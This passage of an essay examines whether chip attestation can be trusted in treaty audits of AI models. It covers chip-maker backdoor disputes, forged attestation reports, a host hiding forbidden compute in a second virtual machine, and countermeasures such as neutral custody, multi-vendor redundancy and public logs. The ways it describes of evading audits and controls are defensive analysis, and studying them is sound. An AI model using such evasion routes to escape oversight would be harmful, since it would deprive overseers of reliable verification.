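In business, Gloria Z writes, the expected adversary is a dishonest operator or service provider that wants to cut corners. In an arms-control treaty on AI, it is a state that has its own intelligence services, has influence over the chip makers and may have had physical access to the data centre beforehand. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on chip makers from one country is probably unacceptable in that setting. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. An American evaluator would presumably have the same objection to processors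 from the Chinese chip maker Hygon.

China has already raised this problem. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) says the regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors and submit supporting documents. It adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors and let nobody access or control them remotely.

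NVIDIA argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that secret access to chips would help hackers. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

Outsiders cannot inspect the H20's closed firmware, so neither the summons nor NVIDIA's denial settles whether the chip has a backdoor. The denial also leaves out a risk that matters for an audit, which is that someone with NVIDIA's certification key could forge a GPU's report even if every chip were exactly as NVIDIA describes it. The Clipper Chip is therefore an awkward example, since attestation also depends on centrally held keys. NVIDIA's keys can only sign, whereas Clipper's stored keys could decrypt, but a forged report can still lead a party to hand over a decryption key.

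American politicians have since given China more reason to worry. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a bill against chip smuggling was moving through Congress in November 2026 as part of the annual defence legislation. Representative Bill Foster, who supported the bill, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that the company could build location tracking into its chips. He planned a stricter bill that would allow a chip to run only with a valid licence. Such a law could let the United States stop an audit on a machine abroad, though it would not by itself expose the weights or the tests.

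Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) describes optional software that would estimate a chip's location using the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in its exchanges with NVIDIA's servers. An evaluator might welcome this software as a defence against diversion attacks, but a rival state could regard it as surveillance.

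A country may also accept foreign chips for business but reject them for sensitive government work, such as an audit under a treaty. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that in the weeks after the summons, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for work related to government or national security.

A treaty may also require more than an attestation can prove. Gloria Z points out that a host could run an approved virtual machine for the inspectors and a second one for forbidden work. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden 1% would reach the 10²⁴ operations of a threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty in

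10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. A perfectly honest chip maker would not solve this problem, because each attestation covers one virtual machine and not the whole building.

### Neutral custody

Under neutral custody, an organisation that both parties accept buys the servers, keeps them in its own building and runs the audit there. It should choose the servers at random from ordinary stock, so that nobody can prepare a special machine. The developer then can't attach a recording device or watch the timing of the model's steps. ANSSI similarly advises users who fear targeted attacks by their cloud provider to switch to one they trust or use their own hardware with physical protection.

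Custody also limits what a dishonest chip maker can do. A GPU with a hidden function cannot send the weights to anyone if the building has no outgoing connection and the custodian keeps or destroys the machines after the audit. Hidden firmware could still falsify the results, although it would have to detect the audit and identify what to change. The parties must also trust the custodian, whose staff have the physical access that the developer gave up. Confidential mode is still useful as a second barrier against those staff.

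Companies could arrange this with existing hardware. Rival states would probably need a site that they guard together, and each would want its own people present whenever anyone opened a machine.

### Chips from several makers

*Attestable Audits* proposes repeating an audit on enclaves from different makers. Suppose each of n machines has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, and the parties accept a finding only if all the machines produce the same result. The chance that all of them are compromised is 0.05ⁿ, while the chance that at least one exposes the secrets is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

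| Machines, each from a different maker | All compromised, so a false finding could pass | At least one compromised, so secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The parties could reduce the risk to the tests by repeating only a sample of them, but every machine would still need the full weights.

The makers also have to be independent of each other. An Intel server and an AMD server with the same NVIDIA GPUs share those GPUs as a possible point of failure, and one government could put pressure on all three companies. It may be difficult to find a GPU with a working confidential mode from a maker in another country, and the developer would have to adapt its inference code to it.

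An investigating agent makes the comparison even harder, because two untampered runs can produce different findings. The second machine should therefore replay the first agent's recorded conversations several times and compare how often the subject model misbehaves. A small difference could come from rounding in different chips, so the parties need to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a warning.

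### Open root-of-trust designs

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that starts first, protects the keys and makes the first measurements. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for roots of trust, so anyone can study their circuits and code. Gloria Z also names the chip company Tropic Square and reports that some of these designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Gloria Z expects open designs to spread, as they did for encryption methods and operating systems that rival parties had to share.

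An open root of trust lets outsiders look for mistakes in the part of the chip that signs reports, and would make it much harder to hide a function in the published design. But the memory controller, the microcode and the rest of the GPU may remain closed, and a flaw there could expose the weights even while the root of trust signs an accurate report. Outsiders also have to trust that the factory built the published design, and that the chip maker has not certified a false key, which an open design does not prevent.

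A physically unclonable function derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so the factory doesn't have to write the key into the chip or keep a copy. Gloria Z suggests using this to bind an identity to one piece of hardware. The chip maker would normally still issue the chip's certificate, though, and could issue another for a chip that doesn't exist. To avoid relying on that certificate, the evaluator could record the chip's public key in person and accept only that key during the audit.

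### Public logs and firmware inspection

Chip makers could publish every certificate they issue and every firmware file they sign in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry would include a hash of the one before, so if an old entry were deleted or changed, the hash in the next entry would no longer match. The parties' key services would reject any chip or firmware that was not in the log.

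A chip maker could then no longer secretly create a special firmware file for one victim. Gloria Z recommends public logs for the same purpose in software, so that a company cannot give one user a version with a backdoor. A log would help less with processor certificates, since one false entry among millions of real ones may go unnoticed. It would not reveal a key extracted from a genuine chip, because the chip's certificate would already be there. Even if someone noticed a false entry, the weights might already have been stolen. The log would mainly raise the chance of discovery, q in the earlier formula. It needs no new hardware, but a chip maker has to agree to it.

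An independent laboratory could show what a logged file does by reading the source code under a confidentiality agreement, compiling it and comparing the hash with the one in the chip's report. Others would then not have to take the chip maker's word for that version of the firmware. The inspection would not cover the silicon, and reviewers can miss flaws, as Trail of Bits did with Meta's system. Gloria Z adds that an auditor with access to a chip maker's factory becomes one more party that everyone else has to trust. Having each side choose its own laboratory would reduce this problem, and rival states would probably insist on it.

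Each firmware update also makes the last inspection outdated. If the chip maker fixes a serious flaw the week before an audit, the parties have to choose between inspected firmware with a known hole and patched firmware that nobody outside the company has read. They should arrange for the laboratory to review security updates at short notice. In its denial of backdoors, NVIDIA names independent validation as part of good security practice, so the parties have good grounds to ask for this access.
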